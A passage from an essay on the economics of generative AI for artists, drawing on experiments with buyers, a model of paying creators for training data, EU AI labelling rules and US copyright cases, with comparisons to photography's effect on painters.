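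The designers lost, although before seeing the AI's idea the amateurs had predicted that their own games would beat its game by 9 cents, and the professionals had predicted 17 cents. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read it. The AI's messages averaged 235 words, compared with 89 in total for a professional's game and 60 for an amateur's, and buyers rated its games as more creative. Designers who watched the AI at work later made games that buyers rated higher, but the designers seem to have been less proud of them.

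The amateurs were at least moderately proud of about four-fifths of the games they designed. On average, they would have paid 41 cents for the chance to design a game, partly because they hoped to earn money from it. If AI took over the task, buyers would have better games, but the designers would lose work they enjoyed. That loss would not show up in the price of the games or the number sold.

### Which goods the results speak for

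The experiments seem to conflict largely because they tested different goods and asked for different kinds of answer.

| Study | What people judged or bought | Kind of answer | Finding | Closest market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imas and Madarász | T-shirts and art prints | Payments | Barring others raised median offers by 100% and 50% | Limited editions |
| Imas and Mandel | Art prints | Bids | Being the only copy added 44% to human work and 21% to AI work | Originals and very small editions |
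| Bellaiche and colleagues | Pictures | Ratings | Human label raised ratings | Opinions and reviews |
| Abel and Johnson | The end of a short story | Payments in money and work | No detectable effect of the label | Fiction by unfamiliar authors |
| Lane and colleagues | Artworks | Auction bids | No preference for human work | Decorative pictures |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | One-minute games | Payments | No detectable effect of the label | Inexpensive digital work by strangers |

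Imas's experiments are most relevant to a painter who sells originals to competing buyers. They give less reason to expect a premium for a stock illustrator, whose pictures anyone can license. Conlon and Schwardmann's games are closer to the illustrator's work, since buyers didn't know the designers and one person's purchase didn't stop anyone else from playing. Lane and colleagues found no premium for artworks, so being a physical object doesn't seem to be enough to earn one. The object may also have to be scarce and wanted by other people.

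Buyers may care more about knowing the maker than about the maker being human. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that their results extend to stars in music or books, and think that buyers who are familiar with a maker might develop a preference that a label doesn't create. Abel and Johnson named a real author, but reading a short biography is very different from following a writer for years. None of these experiments ran the best test, which would offer fans new work by someone they already admire and tell only some of them that AI had made it.

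A known artist may add value to a picture without working on it. *Generative AI and Artists* (2024) found that people would pay more for products decorated with an AI image if the prompt for the image had named an artist. The artist would not be paid unless someone arranged it.

The low sales of AI-generated models on CGTrader, a site for 3D models, may not show that buyers will pay more because a person made something. Fortune (2026) reports that AI generated one in six of the models uploaded there, but that these brought in only 2.6 percent of sales and $1 in every $90 of revenue. The average sale of an AI-generated model therefore brought in about two-fifths as much as the average sale of a human-made one. But customers such as architects and game designers need models that work in their own projects, so they may be avoiding faults in the AI-generated ones without caring who made them.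 Customers of the stock-image site, who could judge a picture by looking at it, bought generated pictures in large numbers at the same price as human-made ones.

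## Where does the comparison break down?

Like the camera, generative AI offers a cheap alternative to work that people used to do by hand. But it does more kinds of work than a camera, learns from the work of the people it competes with, and is improving much faster than the camera did. Its use is also easier to hide, and the pictures it makes may have no legal owner. Any of these differences could make the comparison misleading, but each matters to a forecast only if it changes the machine's price, how good a substitute its work is (*q* in the first section's worked example), or what people will pay for something unique.

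### Anywhere left to retreat to

A camera could record only what stood in front of it, so painters could still offer much that photographers couldn't. A daguerreotypist was unlikely to produce an imagined scene or a river in Monet's brushwork. An AI image generator can produce both, along with twenty rough drafts to choose from. Álvarez-Teleña and Díez-Fernández (2026), in *Advances in Art*, describe this as a difference in kind. They write that earlier tools extended the artist's hand, while generative AI simulates the mind, or at least what a mind produces.

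They still expect artists to find new kinds of work, as the Impressionists did, and propose making art where AI fails. They first suggest hand-drawn diagrams of complex ideas, because they think machines are poor at seeing structure nobody has pointed out yet. But they also call the limit of machine ability a moving threshold, so an artist who builds a career on what this year's models can't do may have to find something else next year. Stock artists who have moved into niches face the same risk.

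A better reply is that, however good a generated picture is, a particular person didn't make it or touch the canvas, and nobody can watch that person perform it. Imas gives the example of Chema Mendez, a Spanish collage artist. A University of Pennsylvania department commissioned him to make a picture celebrating a study in *Nature* on a way to relieve pain without opioids. His family had suffered from opioid addiction. The journal has a strong policy against fully AI-generated images, so Mendez assembled the picture from older art, including poppies by Klimt.

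Imas argues that AI could not have made this piece because it is inseparable from the man who made it. The same is true of anything anyone makes, and that connection raises the price only if the buyer knows the story and cares. The journal's policy probably protected Mendez more reliably.

AI's breadth therefore worsens the forecast for people who sell unsigned work, because *q* rises for many purposes at once and specialising in a style no longer keeps the price up. It has little effect on the value of a unique object or a live performance. It also matters more to newcomers than to people already displaced, because the territory photography left open to painters mainly helped the generation after the portraitists who lost their sitters.

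### Learning from the competition

AI generators learn from existing pictures and prose, so artists' own work can make the generators closer substitutes for the artists. Camera makers didn't need paintings. Some photographers sold photographs of engravings, but copying engravings didn't improve their cameras.

This dependence also gives artists something to sell. Daguerre needed nothing from the painters of 1840, but an AI company may need illustrators' pictures. US courts have not settled whether the company has to pay for them. *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) describes judges' different conclusions about fair use, which the *Kadrey* case illustrates.

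Payment could have a surprising effect, according to Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*. They model a site that sells creators' pictures alongside its own image generator, as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do. There are two creators, one better than the other. Customers' tastes are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with a creator at each end, and a picture is worth less to customers whose taste is further from its creator's style:

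gain from a creator's picture = its quality − distance from the customer's taste − its price

gain from a generated picture = its quality − its price

The second formula has no distance term because a generator trained on both creators' work can match anyone's taste exactly. The quality of its pictures is the average of the two creators' qualities plus the model's quality before it was trained on their work. If either creator leaves, the site loses her pictures and training data, and the generator gets worse. The site sets one price for all creators' pictures and another for generated ones. Creators receive a fixed share of their own sales and leave if their income doesn't cover the cost of staying.

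If the site doesn't pay for training data, it has to price creators' pictures low enough for the weaker creator to find some customers, because it loses her data if she leaves. If it pays both creators a share of the generator's revenue, she will stay even if she sells nothing. The site can then raise the price of creators' pictures and steer customers to the generator, whose price and quality are the same in both cases.

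The table applies the model's formulas to the values in the paper's illustrations, scaled up to 1,000 customers and converted to dollars. Creators receive 30 percent of the revenue from their own pictures. In the last column, they also split 30 percent of the generator's revenue equally.

| | No generator | Generator, data unpaid | Generator, data paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $2.75 | $3.51 | $6.25 |
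| Price of a generated picture | – | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Customers of the stronger creator | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Customers of the generator | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $103 | $52 | $763 |
| Stronger creator's income | $351 | $367 | $904 |

When the site pays for data, the weaker creator loses her last customer, but her income rises nearly fifteenfold. "Displacement" in the paper's title means lost customers, not lost income. Customers pay for much of the change, as the value they get beyond what they spend falls from about $621 to $28. The site also earns less, so with these numbers it would pay for data only if the law required it.

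The gap between the two cases widens as AI improves. If creators aren't paid for their data, the site charges more for generated pictures, but the creators' price and sales don't change. If they are paid, the stronger creator also loses all her customers once generated pictures are as good as hers, although both creators earn more from their data.

The unpaid case seems to overstate how well creators would do. Each of them supplies half the data, so the site needs both. A real stock site has so many contributors that losing one makes almost no difference, so it has little reason to protect anyone's sales. An AI company may also keep what its model has already learned when an artist leaves. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that permanent rights to old work would weaken the site's incentive to preserve creators' sales. The paid case may also be too optimistic, because a share of revenue that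 supports two people may amount to very little when divided among half a million. If the site pays according to how much each creator's work improves the generator, a weaker creator may not earn enough to stay.

Training on artists' work doesn't make any original less unique, but it does raise *q*, and paying the artists doesn't lower it. Payment could even make human-made pictures rarer and more expensive on such a site, with artists living on royalties from the AI. Nothing similar happened to painters, so the history of photography is no guide to how large those royalties might be.

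### Hidden use and credible labels

A sitter in 1845 could usually see whether a picture was a daguerreotype or a painting. Buyers today often can't tell whether a person or AI made a picture, so any premium for human work depends on whether they believe the seller. Suppose buyers would pay $12 for a print that a person had certainly made and $10 for a generated one. If only a fraction *h* of the prints sold as human-made really are, an average buyer should offer

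price = 10 + 2*h*

When half the claims are false, an honest artist gets $11 for work that takes as long as it did before. Some honest artists then give up, so *h* falls and the price drops again.

Hidden use of photography or AI doesn't always destroy the premium for human work. Some Victorian miniaturists probably painted over photographs, yet buyers still paid for miniatures in the 1890s. Hidden use also costs artists nothing where no premium exists. In the experiments with short stories and one-minute games, people knew how the work was labelled, but the labels hardly changed their offers.

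Where there is a premium, the law could help protect it by requiring labels. The main attempt so far is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a July amendment postponed the act's rules on high-risk AI but did not change the substance of its transparency duties.

Article 50 sets different rules for companies that supply generators and people who publish the results. Suppliers must put a machine-readable mark in generated text, pictures, sound and video, and must give people a way to detect it. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that suppliers whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

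Publishers have a much narrower duty to add a label that people can see or hear. According to the European Commission's July guidelines (2026), this duty covers *deepfakes*, which are generated or altered pictures, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. It also covers text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has properly checked it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

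The Commission's examples show how much falls outside the labelling duty. An AI-generated fantasy novel needs no label, and neither does a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or a cartoon of a historical event. A self-published AI-generated book about climate change does need one if nobody competent has reviewed it. A film with a digitally rejuvenated actor needs a disclosure, but one that doesn't spoil the film. Art Basel points out that galleries and museums will have to label only deepfakes, and may do so discreetly. Publishers who must label their work can use an EU icon from the Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

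These rules are meant to keep people from being fooled about the world, so they do little to help someone who wants to know who did the work. Most of the romances and fan art in the earlier sections would need no visible label. A photorealistic picture of a tennis ball is harder to classify, because the guidelines count misleading pictures of objects as deepfakes but don't treat realism alone as decisive.

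The hidden marks may prove more useful, since a shop or a suspicious buyer could check for them. But a missing mark doesn't show that a person made the picture. The picture may date from before the rules, or someone may have removed the mark or used software whose developer ignored the law. Artists who want to charge a premium for human-made work will therefore have to supply their own evidence, such as sketches, recordings of the work in progress or a dealer's records. European law separately forbids sellers to mislead consumers about a product's main characteristics, which may discourage outright lies. Calling a generated print "hand-drawn" would probably break that rule.

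Hiding the use of AI doesn't make a generated picture any better, so it doesn't change *q* for buyers who care only about how a picture looks. It lowers the human-made premium, and so the price, mostly for artists the buyer has never heard of. Well-known artists gain another advantage, because someone buying from a known painter's dealer already has a reason to believe that a person made the picture.

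### Pictures without an owner

In 1882 the New York photographer Napoleon Sarony took a portrait of Oscar Wilde, and the Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company sold copies of it without permission. Congress had extended copyright to photographs in 1865, but when Sarony sued, the company argued that a photograph was the product of a machine and had no author. The Supreme Court upheld Sarony's claim in *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884) because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and drapery, and arranged the light, so the picture expressed his own idea. The Court left open whether an ordinary photograph, taken without such choices, would qualify for copyright.

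American courts have so far refused copyright to pictures with no human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his "Creativity Machine" as its only author. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 2025), holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author. It didn't consider the argument that Thaler was the author because he had built and used the machine, since he hadn't raised it in time. IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) notes that the ruling doesn't bar registration of every work made with AI.

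On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). That left the ruling in place, but the Court could still take up the question in a later case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*, 2026).

The harder question is how much a person has to contribute. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with the image generator Midjourney, and it won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* explains that Allen compares his work to a photographer's and relies on *Sarony*. The Copyright Office replies that copyright covers only what a human expressed. He had refused its request to leave the generated parts out of his claim. His lawsuit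 was still awaiting a decision in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

If Allen wins, this difference between AI and photography will shrink a good deal. Photographers also had to wait for the law, since *Sarony* came 45 years after Daguerre's announcement. But Sarony arranged the scene he photographed, while someone who writes a prompt leaves most of the details to the software. Allen has a better case if his 600 prompts determined those details than if he mainly kept trying until he liked the result.

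Copyright lets a photographer who has promised a limited edition stop strangers from printing more. The seller of a wholly generated picture can make the same promise, but in the United States copyright gives the seller no way to stop anyone who has the file. Imas and Mandel found that exclusivity adds less to the price of a generated print, and the lack of copyright protection is one more reason to expect this. It may also lead a publisher who wants sole use of a cartoon character to hire an illustrator.

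For ordinary pictures, the lack of copyright in AI-generated work could hurt human artists. A brochure designer doesn't mind if others use the same picture of a tennis ball, and a picture that anyone may copy can be free. The early history of photography also suggests that many buyers don't need exclusive rights. American photographers had no federal copyright for their first 26 years, and the portrait trade boomed anyway, since few people wanted to copy a stranger's portrait. Piracy matters when many people want the same picture, as they did with Oscar Wilde's portrait.

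The rule is also hard to enforce if people don't admit to using AI. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* reports that Allen didn't mention AI in his application, and that the Office already knew about the picture because of the prize. A less famous picture might have been registered. On the whole, American law makes generated pictures less exclusive and perhaps cheaper, but no worse as substitutes for most everyday uses.

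### Less time to adjust

Nearly fifty years passed between the daguerreotype and half-tone printing, but generative AI has affected sales much sooner. Within four years of the first widely used image generators, sales of stock images made without AI had fallen by an estimated 28 percent, and books with substantial AI text made up about a fifth of sales in the Amazon sample.

A slow decline does less harm because people can retire before their trade disappears. If careers last forty years and a trade has equal numbers of workers of every age, one worker in forty retires each year. At that rate, a trade that stopped recruiting would take nearly twelve years to shrink by 29 percent. The number of stock artists working without AI fell by an estimated 29 percent in less than four years, so retirement can't explain most of the fall. But many stock artists sell pictures as a sideline and can leave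 more easily than an engraver could, so the fall probably caused less hardship than an equal one would have in 1880.

Change was also fast for some people in the nineteenth century. Engravers who trained in the 1870s saw their trade almost disappear before they were fifty. Customers don't always adopt a new tool as soon as it works. Art Basel cites a British government report from June 2026 that found 22 percent of visual arts businesses using generative AI, compared with 51 percent in the wider creative sector. Artists whose clients are slow to change have more time to prepare, but they may not know how much.

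How fast the machine improves matters most to people deciding whether to train. In the first section's example, painters lost their last customer when *q* reached 0.45. If *q* starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.003 a year, that takes fifty years, which is longer than most careers. If it rises by 0.03 a year, it takes five, and someone who spends four of them at art school has one year left to sell paintings. These rates are invented, but they show why a skill can be worth learning if the machine improves slowly but not if it improves quickly, even if it ends up equally good in both cases.

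Fast improvement can also make the new jobs short-lived. A miniaturist who learned to colour photographs in the 1850s could expect to use the skill for decades. On Mihuashi, the demand for artists to make small changes may have lasted less than three years, until GPT-4o could make them.
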